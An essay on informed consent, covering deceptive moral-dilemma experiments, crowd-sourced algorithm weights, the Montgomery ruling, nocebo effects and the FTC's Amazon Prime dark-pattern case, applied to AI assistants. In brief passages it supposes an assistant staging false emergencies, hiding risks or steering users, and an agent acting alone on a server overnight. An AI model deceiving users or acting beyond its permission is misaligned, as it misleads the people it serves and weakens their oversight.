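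In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues had 794 participants choose between letting two people receive a real, painful but safe shock and redirecting it to a third. Participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, according to the abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Either way, the study found more of a connection than the mouse experiment detected.

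Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain evenly. Others gave reasons that the trolley problem doesn't cover. One said the two people sitting together at least had each other, and another did not want to be responsible for overruling fate.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) gave 301 participants trolley problems with other participants' $1 bonuses on the tracks instead of people, and some of the bonuses really were destroyed. The same participants had answered life-and-death versions four or five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the fewest deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to always destroy the fewest bonuses. In the harder cases, with bonuses on both tracks, the difference was only 7 points and may have been due to chance. Hypothetical answers seem to help predict what people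 will do, but not well enough to replace a particular person's decision.

### What researchers owe people they deceive

The experimenter in Ghent overstated the stakes. The students believed their choice was real, but it was staged and no mouse received a shock. Ender made the opposite mistake when he took a real war for a simulation. Some of the students left the room believing for a moment that they had just hurt an animal.

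The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the value of the study justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause them physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as they can, preferably as soon as the person has finished taking part, and let people withdraw their data.

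An ethics board in Ghent approved the mouse experiment in advance. Before entering the laboratory, students heard that they would face a real ethical decision and could leave at any time with full course credit. One student left on seeing the cages. Right after the countdown, a second experimenter took each of the others to another room, explained the experiment's purpose and reassured them that the mice were unharmed.

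A debriefing corrects the false belief, but people also learn from it that experimenters lie. Colman and colleagues cite evidence that deceived participants stay suspicious for months, which may spoil later studies by other researchers. Experimental economists have banned deception since the 1990s for this reason. Bostyn and Roets answer that good debriefing can offset the risk and that some questions about harm can't be studied any other way.

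The later experiments weaken that defense a little, since real shocks and real bonuses made lying about the harm unnecessary. But they also changed the dilemma. Bostyn and colleagues argued in 2018 that someone who volunteers for a shock is a different kind of victim from someone tied to a track. Losing a dollar is also a minor harm. An AI assistant that staged false emergencies to learn its user's values would have a much weaker excuse, because it would need the same user to believe its next warning.

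### How answers become weights

When developers turn answers to moral dilemmas into rules, the questions look hypothetical, but the answers may end up deciding real cases. Debriefing people afterwards has limited value because they need to know about this possible use while they can still think about their answer or decline to give one.

The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Anyone could take part, and many participants were young, educated men. The site told visitors it was gathering human views on the moral decisions of machines, which fairly describes an opinion poll but gave them less reason to think of themselves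 as voters.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) then used answers from 1.3 million of these visitors as votes in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Their program estimates how much weight each visitor gives to features such as the number of people saved and their ages. It averages these weights across visitors, uses the averages to score each outcome, and picks the outcome with the higher score.

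Suppose Ann gives 1 point for each life saved and 1.4 extra if the life is a child's, while Ben gives 1 point for any life. A car can save either two adults or one child. Ann would save the child, by 2.4 points to 2, and Ben would save the adults, by 2 to 1. A rule that averages their bonuses gives a child 0.7 extra, so it saves the adults, by 2 to 1.7. Neither chose that bonus, and Ann may not have known she was setting one.

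The system was a research prototype, not software for a car on the road. A government might also have refused to allow it. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to save the young, but in 2017 a German ethics commission had already ruled out choosing between victims by age.

Kidney exchanges are closer to existing practice, because computers already match donors with patients. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) proposed breaking such ties with weights based on public opinion.

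They first asked people which facts about a patient should count. Then nearly 300 online workers chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The researchers converted these choices into weights with a standard formula:

chance that people choose patient A over patient B = A's weight ÷ (A's weight + B's weight)

If 80% of people choose A over B, A's weight is four times B's. In simulated exchanges, the exact weights made little difference, but the ranking mattered, and patients with low-ranked profiles received fewer kidneys than when the algorithm ignored profiles. Freedman and colleagues did not use the weights on real patients. If a hospital adopted them, a worker's quick opinion about heavy drinkers would help decide which of them stayed on dialysis, and the worker could not have known that from the question "Which of these patients should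 get the kidney?"

WeBuildAI had the most open arrangement of the three. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI: Participatory Framework for Algorithmic Governance*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organizations serving people in need. The participants were the charity's staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organizations. They knew they were helping to design a rule for the charity's deliveries, and the rule would affect many of them.

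Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty and the date of their last donation. A program learned a model of each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever version represented them better. For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients and gives more points to those near the top. The staff's models count for more than the donors'. The system recommends the recipients with the most points.

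Lee and colleagues tested the rule on past donations, where it sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers drive further. Their paper does not report using it for live deliveries. Even so, the project shows that a developer can tell people what their answers are for and still get usable answers. However, a few dozen people with a stake in the charity are easier to inform than millions of strangers on a website, and they may also have pushed for rules that favored their own group.

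### Do people stand by their answers?

People may answer the same moral dilemma differently on different days. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) held ten sessions over two weeks in which they asked people the same questions about who should receive a kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. They were less consistent when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

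In a large survey, much of this inconsistency will cancel out if people are as likely to switch one way as the other. It matters more for a model of a single person, such as those in WeBuildAI, or for an assistant that learns its user's values from a handful of questions. Some changes also aren't random. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025), people faced a series of realistic dilemmas, and learning from the good or bad consequences changed how much they relied on moral rules. A rule fixed before anyone has seen its results can't reflect such learning.

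Even stable answers may not fit the formula. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about their decisions on which patient should get a kidney. The participants used various methods, including shortcuts, and were sometimes unsure because they wanted more information. Suppose someone considers drinking only when two patients are about the same age. A model that always deducts the same number of points for drinking will misrepresent how that person decides, even if it predicts most of their answers.

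Hypothetical dilemmas can also miss what people care about by leaving out past events. Many of the participants who redirected real shocks wanted to spare whoever had suffered the first time, which a rule can do only if it keeps a record. WeBuildAI included the date of each recipient's last donation, but the Moral Machine gave no history for its crashes.

### Is a calm answer a better one?

Even if imagined answers predict behavior poorly, a developer could reply that an AI's rules shouldn't be modeled on behavior. People who imagine a dilemma have no time pressure and nothing to gain. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' study, the people who imagined the choice said they would pay to protect a stranger, while a separate group who faced it kept most of the money. Hardly anyone would want an AI to learn its ethics from the second group. Legislators write rules in advance for much the same reason,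 since a driver about to crash can't stop to think about what cars in general should do.

The argument is convincing where temptation explains the difference between real and hypothetical answers. It is weaker for the mouse experiment, where students had no money at stake and chose the smaller total harm more often with live animals in front of them. Bostyn suggests, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, that people who only imagine a choice can pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result. If so, their calm may come from not taking the question seriously.

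Answers to hypothetical dilemmas aren't necessarily impartial, either. Kahane, Everett and colleagues argue in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015) that being willing to sacrifice one person to save several doesn't in itself show concern for everyone's good. In the questionnaires, the Ghent students who approved more of such sacrifices tended to score slightly higher on antisocial traits and slightly lower on empathy.

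It is also hard to tell a reasoned answer from a gut reaction. An influential theory holds that emotion makes people refuse to sacrifice anyone, while slower reasoning leads them to choose whatever saves the most lives. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) objects that researchers often infer the kind of thinking from the answer and then treat the answer as evidence for the theory. A developer who keeps only the answers that look "rational" would make the same mistake.

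If calm answers are in fact better, that is a reason to describe an imaginary case, give people plenty of time and leave out the electrodes, but not to hide how the answers will be used. Citizens who vote on a transplant law know that it will affect real patients, but they don't have to choose between two of them at the bedside. A survey could create the same distance by saying, "Imagine two patients and one kidney. A hospital may use answers like yours to decide who goes first when other factors are equal."

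The second sentence might change some answers. A respondent whose father is 70 might give age less weight, and a developer might call that bias. But the respondent may also be thinking for the first time about what the rule would do to someone. The developer could measure the change by leaving out the notice for half of the respondents, as long as it asks that half before using their answers in the rule.

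The notice must also be true. "You are deciding who gets a kidney" would have been false for Freedman and colleagues' online workers, because their choices affected only simulated patients. Visitors to the Moral Machine were likewise not deciding who would die in a crash. If a study's results have no planned use, researchers could accurately tell participants, "This is research, and we will ask you again before anyone uses your answers for real patients," as long as they keep a way to contact them.

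## Montgomery v Lanarkshire and the doctor's duty to disclose risks

Survey researchers may worry that an honest notice will change people's answers. Doctors have long had a similar worry about warning patients of risks, and British judges have ruled on whether it justifies not telling them. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2015) concerned an obstetrician who didn't mention a risk because she expected patients who knew about it to refuse the type of birth she recommended.

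Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first child in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to make babies large, especially around the shoulders. Diabetic mothers who give birth vaginally have a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders are too wide to follow. In about 70% of cases, staff can free the baby by forcing the mother's knees up toward her shoulders. Otherwise they may have to push the head back in and operate, or cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis. About 11% of mothers with shoulder dystocia bleed heavily after the birth, and 3.8% have the most severe kind of tear. The baby is less likely to suffer lasting harm. The court put the risk of damage to the nerves of the arm at about 1 in 500, and the risk of brain damage or death much lower.

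The obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told Mrs Montgomery that her baby was larger than usual but did not mention shoulder dystocia. Mrs Montgomery said more than once that she was afraid the baby was too big. McLellan assured her that she could deliver vaginally and that the staff would perform a caesarean if difficulties arose. McLellan decided against another scan because the results were making her patient anxious. She would have offered a caesarean if she had estimated the baby's birth weight at more than 4 kg, but her estimate was 3.9 kg. She had calculated that weight for a date five days before the planned birth, and she later accepted that an estimate for the correct date would have been above 4 kg.

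The baby weighed 4.25 kg, and his shoulder got stuck. Freeing him took 12 minutes, during which the compressed umbilical cord deprived him of oxygen. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs and nerve damage that paralyzed one arm. A planned caesarean would have spared him both injuries. His mother lost in two Scottish courts before all seven Supreme Court justices ruled in her favor.

### Who decides what a patient needs to hear

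The Scottish courts had followed a rule from two English cases, Bolam (1957) and Sidaway (1985). Under this rule, a doctor who didn't mention a risk was normally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would also have left it out. Two experts testified that McLellan's approach was acceptable. The courts added that Mrs Montgomery had expressed worry but had not asked about specific risks, and that McLellan therefore had no duty to describe them.

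The UK Supreme Court objected that this gives the least information to the people who need it most, since a patient who has never heard of shoulder dystocia can't ask about it. Under the old rule, how much a patient learned also depended on how much their doctor respected patients' choices. Even Lord Diplock, the judge who defended the rule most strongly in Sidaway, admitted that he would want to know the risks himself, "as a highly educated man of experience".

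Under the new rule, doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if it meets either part of a two-part test:

- A reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would probably consider it significant.

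The second part comes from an Australian case about an eye operation that risked blinding the patient in one eye. She was already blind in the other, so the risk mattered far more to her than to most people. The justices also refused to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material, because a risk's importance depends on how the injury would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are.

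The first part of the test closely resembles one in *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk, had back surgery in 1959 and was partly paralyzed afterwards. His surgeon, William Spence, later put the risk of paralysis at around 1%. Canterbury's mother had asked Spence whether the operation was serious, and he had told her it was no more serious than any other. He testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice, partly because it might deter patients from having surgery they needed.

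The D.C. Circuit held that the patient's need for information determines what the doctor must disclose, whatever other doctors customarily say. It ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Spence should have mentioned the risk. It also held that doctors needn't disclose remote risks that wouldn't matter to the decision, or dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection after an operation.

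### When telling people would change their decision

McLellan said that if she mentioned shoulder dystocia to every diabetic patient, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", and that having one was not in their interests. Her prediction was a reason to tell them, because a fact that would lead most patients to choose a different treatment is almost certainly one that reasonable patients consider significant. The UK Supreme Court treated her testimony as support for its conclusion that she should have disclosed the risk.

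The same testimony helped Mrs Montgomery prove that McLellan's silence had caused the injury. To win compensation, she had to show that she would probably have chosen a caesarean if she had known the risk. She said she would have, but the trial judge did not believe her. Injured patients may be sincerely mistaken about what they would have chosen, and the D.C. Circuit had called a patient's testimony on this hardly more than a guess. It preferred to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done. The Scottish case had better evidence than most, because McLellan herself was sure her patient would have asked for a caesarean.

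Patients may refuse a treatment because they misunderstand its dangers, so an expected change of mind doesn't always prove that a fact is material. Someone who hears "cerebral palsy" and "one in ten" together may think that one baby in ten is brain-damaged. Doctors can deal with this by giving separate figures for dystocia and for lasting injury, along with the risks of a caesarean. They can also recommend what they think is best. If doctors withhold the risks to avoid misunderstanding, patients who would have understood them can't act on them.

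A doctor must disclose a material risk even if the patient would have made the same choice after hearing it. A mother who would have chosen a vaginal birth anyway would win no compensation for not being told about the risk of dystocia, but the doctor should still have told her.

The Scottish courts had focused on the tiny risk of serious injury to the baby. Lady Hale, one of the justices, pointed out that this left out what the mother might go through during the birth. An AI agent that plans to replace a database could make a similar mistake if it reports only that permanent data loss is unlikely and doesn't mention a one in ten chance that its user will spend the night restoring backups.

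### Which alternatives a doctor must mention

Neil McCulloch died of a heart condition, and his family argued in the UK Supreme Court that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs (*McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, 2023). She had not considered them appropriate because he said he was not in pain and she had no clear diagnosis of the inflammation they might have treated. Other doctors might have prescribed them, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her view.

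The court ruled against the family and held that the old professional test still determines which alternatives are reasonable. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, where a doctor rules out six on grounds that other responsible doctors would accept. She must tell the patient about the other four, with their risks and benefits, but needn't mention the six. The judges didn't want to bombard patients with information or make doctors describe treatments they consider unsuitable.

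*Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that it is inconsistent with Montgomery and could undo much of the progress that case made. The ruling is hardest to defend where a doctor has ruled out a treatment that she knows responsible colleagues would offer. She needn't mention it, so the patient may never learn that doctors disagree and that a second opinion might be worthwhile. But a doctor has to know what to disclose before any court has heard expert evidence, and a patient given ten options may understand none of them well.

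The ruling is a weak model for AI assistants. No professional body endorses an assistant's shortlist, and Banchio and colleagues' restaurant example shows how an assistant can steer people by how it presents their options. An assistant can also disclose its filtering briefly. "I ruled out six other fixes. Show them?" takes a second to read, and only interested people have to see the list.

### Signing without understanding

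Doctors often fail to give patients this information, and patients often fail to understand it. *Surgical informed consent practice and associated factors among adult postoperative patients*, a study of 310 people in Ethiopian hospitals, found that 99% of patients or their relatives had signed a consent form, but only 55.5% said anyone had told them about possible complications, and 15.2% said anyone had told them whether there were alternatives. In *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent*, a study of 298 women who had surgery at another Ethiopian hospital, only 3% had read the form. Patients may forget what they were told, but a signature is still poor evidence that a doctor disclosed anything.

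*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested what participants in clinical trials understood. Most people knew they could withdraw, but many did not understand the risks or the use of placebos. The results varied widely, partly because some researchers tested people within an hour and others waited years. In an Argentine study, 51.4% of patients rated their own knowledge as high but only 14.3% scored high on a test, so asking people whether they understand is a weak check.

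Clearer explanations can help patients understand, which is a reason to improve disclosure rather than give up on it. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes a British project in which patients given both the standard form and one written for their knee operation scored 81% for understanding, compared with 57% for those given only the standard form. In the Romanian study *Understanding Informed Consent*, participants averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standardized scenario, though they weren't deciding about their own surgery.

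More information doesn't always make a decision clearer. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarizes an earlier review, which found that people given more information and time to reflect tended to know more about the trial but were less likely to join it. The review also suggested that there is an optimal amount of detail about side effects. The drop in consent isn't a harm in itself, since some people may have had good reasons to refuse, but too much information is a problem when it makes people miss the facts that matter. The UK Supreme Court recognized this when it held that doctors don't fulfill their duty by overwhelming patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

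### When the warning causes the symptom

The nocebo effect is a stronger objection to disclosure, because a warning can cause the side effects it describes. The clearest measurements come from patients who already expected side effects. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) recruited 60 people who had given up statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Each received 12 bottles in random order, one per month: four with statins, four with identical placebo tablets and four empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily from 0 to 100.

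| Month | Average symptom score |
|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 |
| Placebo | 15.4 |
| Statin | 16.3 |

Howard and colleagues calculated how much of the increase on statins also occurred on placebo:

(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms thus came from taking a tablet rather than from the drug in it. But participants knew when their bottle was empty, and *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* notes that the trial did not rule out explanations other than expectation. The trial also did not compare people who had heard a warning with people who hadn't.

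An older heart trial came closer to doing so. According to the review *The Nocebo Effect*, some patients' consent forms mentioned that the drugs could upset the stomach. Stomach symptoms and decisions to stop treatment showed a sixfold larger increase among those patients than among patients whose forms did not mention it. But this was a retrospective analysis of a trial that had randomized the drugs rather than the forms, so other differences between the patients could have contributed.

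Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Holzhüter and Hamann (2020), in *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, gave 51 psychiatric patients a pill they knew was a placebo in place of their sleeping medication. Patients who had received thorough information about side effects did not feel significantly more impaired than those who had received little, but the pilot was so small that it could easily have missed a real effect. Church, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, reviewed 13 experiments and found nocebo effects in several but not all of them. In one non-randomized study, patients who had not been told about side effects reported more of them and were more likely to stop their medication.

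Doctors therefore have good reason to word risks carefully, for example by saying how many people have no side effects, but less reason to hide them. In the statin trial, each participant saw their own results and discussed them with a doctor and nurse. Six months later, half were back on statins. There was no comparison group, so some might have restarted anyway, but it seems that patients can hear an honest explanation of the nocebo effect and still accept treatment.

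Most AI requests don't have this problem. For example, warning users that a command will delete their tax records doesn't make the deletion more likely. But an assistant that advises people about medicines has to consider whether warning them about a harm could make that harm more likely.

### When a doctor may stay silent

Under the therapeutic exception, doctors may withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. The D.C. Circuit warned in 1972 that the exception could "devour the disclosure rule itself" if it covered every patient who might refuse treatment. The UK Supreme Court likewise held that doctors can't use it to prevent a choice they think is wrong. The exception didn't cover McLellan's silence, because she was trying to avoid caesareans rather than protect an unusually fragile patient. An AI assistant would have even less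 excuse for withholding risks, because it usually can't examine its user and may belong to a company that profits if the user agrees.

In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking. According to the D.C. Circuit, the harm from waiting must be imminent and greater than any harm the treatment threatens, and doctors should try to reach a relative if there is time. An agent that discovers a leak of customer records at 3 a.m. might disconnect the server if it can't reach anyone, then report what it did. Deleting the server would be much harder to justify, because disconnecting it stops the leak and is easy to reverse.

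A doctor also needn't describe the risks to a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not discuss them. A user could likewise tell an assistant to skip the details, but the assistant shouldn't infer this from fast clicking, which may only be a sign of approval fatigue. Choosing not to hear about risks to themselves also doesn't entitle users to ignore risks to others.

### From the clinic to the approval prompt

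Montgomery governs healthcare, so it doesn't directly create duties for a coding agent or a survey, but its central argument applies whenever an AI knows more about the consequences than the person it asks. A user who doesn't know that a script will delete files can't ask about the deletion, just as Mrs Montgomery couldn't ask about dystocia.

The professional relationship is harder to apply to an AI assistant. Patients rely on doctors to act in their interests, and they can sue or complain to a regulator when doctors fail them. People may trust an assistant just as much without having the same protection. This makes it more important for the assistant to state the stakes, and someone else has to be accountable for what it leaves out.

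An AI also has less time than a doctor to discuss a decision. Mrs Montgomery went to her clinic every two weeks, while volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically decided on a conventional approval prompt in about 16 seconds. An AI can't hold a consultation over every command, but it can put the material fact in the prompt and answer questions immediately at any hour, which few doctors can do.

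Finally, a doctor usually advises one identifiable patient. An AI personal assistant may be in a similar position. If it knows that its user has a tax inspection on Monday, it should treat the loss of receipts as more serious than it otherwise would. An AI surveying a million strangers can apply only the reasonable-person part of the test, and reasonable people differ about what matters to them. Some of Project Maven's image labelers might have had no objection to military work, while others might have refused it on any terms. In such cases the asker should disclose facts that matter to a sizable minority, even if most people wouldn't care.

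### When software reads the X-ray

Some AI systems already make decisions about patients. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) discuss tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana. They argue that patients often don't know that software is assessing them, how often it is wrong or how to ask for a human opinion. They propose that clinics tell patients when an AI is involved, guarantee that a human can override it and explain its results in terms that suit local patients.

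Their evidence comes mostly from published studies and descriptions of the systems. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand these tools, so it's hard to say how many are unaware of them. It's also debatable whether the use of software is always material. If a program reads X-rays as well as a radiologist, some patients may not care that it was used as long as a radiologist checks the result, though they have more reason to care if nobody does. In an early Tanzanian evaluation, a tuberculosis program scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that, given one person with the disease and one without, it would rate the sick person as more likely to have it 84% of the time.

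In a clinic without a radiologist, a patient who refuses the software may get no reading at all, so a frightening warning about AI could do more harm than the software's errors. A clinic could say, "A computer checked your X-ray, and no doctor has looked at it. It can miss tuberculosis, so come back if you keep coughing." The patient can act on this warning without knowing how the program works.

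### People who never agreed

A missed case of tuberculosis also endangers the patient's family and neighbors. The patient may accept the software's error rate for themselves, but not for other people. Montgomery offers little guidance on risks to others, because it rests on people's right to decide about risks to their own lives and bodies. Mrs Montgomery could weigh the danger to her son as well as to herself, but pregnancy is unusual because any way of delivering the baby also affects the mother's body. A user who approves a command has no comparable authority to accept risks for strangers.

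Disclosure has a different purpose when the risks fall on third parties. It lets the person asked refuse to take part, choose a safer option or consult the people affected. In the home assistant example, a user who learns that half the receipts belong to his wife can ask her before deleting them. If he goes ahead anyway, he shares the blame, but his approval doesn't waive her claim to the receipts. Nor can a company excuse a dangerous action by showing that one user read an accurate warning and clicked to approve it.

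Third parties need other protections, such as privacy law, limits on what an agent may do and safety standards for medical software. A clinic should not use a tuberculosis program that misses too many cases, however clearly it explains the error rate. When the risk is low enough to permit, people still need to hear about it, because a patient who knows the program can miss an infection may cover their mouth on the bus and return for another test.

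## Amazon Prime and the law on deceptive design

Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician kept quiet because she thought it was better for her patient. A company that sells subscriptions has a financial motive to keep quiet, since some customers won't buy if they notice the price. Deceptive design, also called a dark pattern, is an interface that leads people into choices they would not make if they understood them. One of the best-documented cases is the sign-up process for Amazon Prime, a subscription for fast delivery and streaming video that cost $14.99 a month in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, sued Amazon over the sign-up process that year.

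### A shipping button that started a subscription

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes a page that shoppers who weren't Prime members couldn't skip on the way to checkout. In May 2018, the page had a large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, which became a paid subscription after 30 days unless the shopper canceled. The trial went ahead even if the shopper then bought nothing.

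The page combined several ways of hiding what a click would do, and other checkout screens added more.

| Technique | Amazon's version, according to the FTC | What a shopper could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal buttons | A bright orange button to join and a plain blue link to decline | That it was possible to check out without joining |
| Misleading label | A button that mentioned shipping but not Prime | That the click started a subscription |
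| Buried terms | Small print at the bottom of the page, which many phone users had to scroll to see | The price, and that the charge would recur |
| Preselected option | A list of delivery choices with the Prime trial already selected | That leaving the list alone led toward membership |

The link to decline read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Designers call this confirmshaming because it makes refusal sound foolish. It could also overstate what people lost by refusing. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) notes that Amazon told some shoppers they would "save" by joining when their order was already large enough for free shipping.

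Some versions were worse than others. By late 2022, one page showed the price and the automatic renewal beside the delivery costs as well as in the small print. People who kept the preselected delivery option still had to click through another page about Prime before Amazon enrolled them. Whether a reasonable shopper would have understood that they were joining Prime therefore depends partly on which screens they saw.

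### Six clicks to leave

People could join Prime with one or two clicks, but canceling online took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon internally called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

The cancellation process began with a button labeled "End Membership", which only opened a page reminding subscribers of the benefits they had used. Another page offered discounts and other payment plans. The last page had five buttons. One ended the membership immediately and another stopped it from renewing, while the other three paused it, kept it or set a reminder. On a phone, the process took eight pages.

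A group of Amazon employees reported that some people left the cancellation process partway through, believing they had already canceled. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon relabeled one of the buttons "Continue to Cancel" so that people wouldn't expect clicking it to cancel their membership immediately. Amazon didn't make the same change for American customers until October 2022, and didn't shorten the process for them until the following spring.

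Amazon showed some useful information to subscribers who tried to cancel. They may want to know about a cheaper plan, or that an unused offer will expire. But Amazon could have put those facts on one page, next to a button that canceled the subscription.

### What Amazon's own tests found

In 2018, Amazon tested clearer wording on a small group of American shoppers. It changed the orange button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the link to "No Thanks" and moved the price out of the small print. According to the FTC, fewer people signed up, and Amazon dropped the changes. The following year, a senior executive told staff to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups". Amazon made similar improvements across the United States in September 2020, but reversed them after subscriptions fell and Prime looked likely to miss its financial goals.

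In these tests, disclosure reduced sign-ups. The public copy of the complaint omits the size of the drop, but the drop suggests that the price and the existence of a subscription were material to some shoppers. The lost sign-ups would not necessarily all have been accidental. "Free shipping" is a more attractive phrase than "free trial", and some people may have passed up a service they would have liked.

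The better evidence of accidental sign-ups comes from Amazon's customers and staff. When Amazon surveyed people who canceled, some chose the answer "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". A 2019 memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a problem. But several employees testified that only a small number of people had joined unintentionally. The public documents leave out the survey percentages, so outsiders can't tell how small that number was.

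The tests also show why a company may keep a design its own researchers dislike. Amazon judged the Prime team by its number of subscribers and a separate design team partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. A clearer question counted as a failure for the Prime team. An AI company would create the same incentive if it judged a coding agent by the share of its requests that users approve.

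### A ruling on timing, then a settlement

The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on subscriptions and other deals in which a seller treats silence as agreement to pay. The seller must disclose the material terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

On September 17, 2025, the District Court ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement, because it collected billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. The judge left the other main questions to a jury. The FTC could point to a checkout page where Amazon called Prime "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments". Amazon had expert testimony that shoppers were familiar with such layouts, and studies in which people found and completed the cancellation process without trouble.

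The jury never decided. As Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, recounts, the two sides settled on the second day of a trial that was due to last about a month. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) also contains design requirements for Prime:

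- The button for joining must mention Prime membership, as in "Join Prime".
- The page must have a clear option to decline, without wording such as "I don't want free shipping".
- The price and the automatic renewal must appear on the sign-up page.
- Amazon must disclose all material terms before it takes billing details.
- Customers must be able to cancel through the medium they used to join, by a process that isn't difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

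The order defines "material" as "likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". A company can check by experiment whether information meets this definition, which it can't do with the reasonable-person test in Montgomery. Amazon in effect ran such an experiment when it tried out the clearer page.

EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) criticizes the settlement as too small and too vague about what counts as a simple way to cancel. EPIC, a privacy group, had complained about the designs years earlier. Amazon was earning about $25 billion a year from Prime fees, so the settlement equals roughly five weeks of that income. The order also doesn't limit the number of clicks needed to cancel. But a company could meet a fixed limit with three confusing pages, and a general standard also covers tricks that nobody has invented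 yet.

The FTC estimates that the designs affected 35 million people, so an equal split of the refund money would give each person about $43. The original order capped refunds at $51. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order raised the cap to $200 and made all the remaining payments automatic. Automatic payment seems fairer, since people who never noticed the subscription may not notice an invitation to claim a refund. Amazon had paid back more than $845 million by September 2026, according to the FTC's refund page.

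Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and maintains that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" and work hard to make joining and canceling clear and simple. It told HomePage News that it had already made the changes the FTC demanded. DRG News (2025) reports that Amazon was confident of winning but wanted to avoid years of trial and appeals, while an FTC official thought the company had seen within a few days that it was going to lose. Each side had reason to describe the outcome this way. The ruling on billing details is a court's finding, but the claim that Amazon knowingly tricked millions of people remains an allegation, though a good deal of evidence supports it.

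### How far design can change a decision

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how many people a misleading design can trick, which the Amazon documents don't show. After a survey about privacy, they told nearly 2,000 Americans that they had been signed up for a data protection plan with a monthly fee, and gave them a chance to decline. The plan didn't exist, but participants had reason to think they would pay for it. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

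| Design | How participants could decline | Share who kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Choose between "Accept" and "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Choose "Other options" over a recommended "Accept", then confirm that they did not want to protect their data | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The same, then wait through screens about identity theft and answer a confusing final question | 41.9% |

The mild design more than doubled the number of people who kept the plan. The plan's price made no detectable difference, though some participants saw a fee of $2.99 a month and others $8.99. People weighing the plan's cost against its benefits should have cared about a threefold difference, so many of those who accepted were probably not making that comparison.

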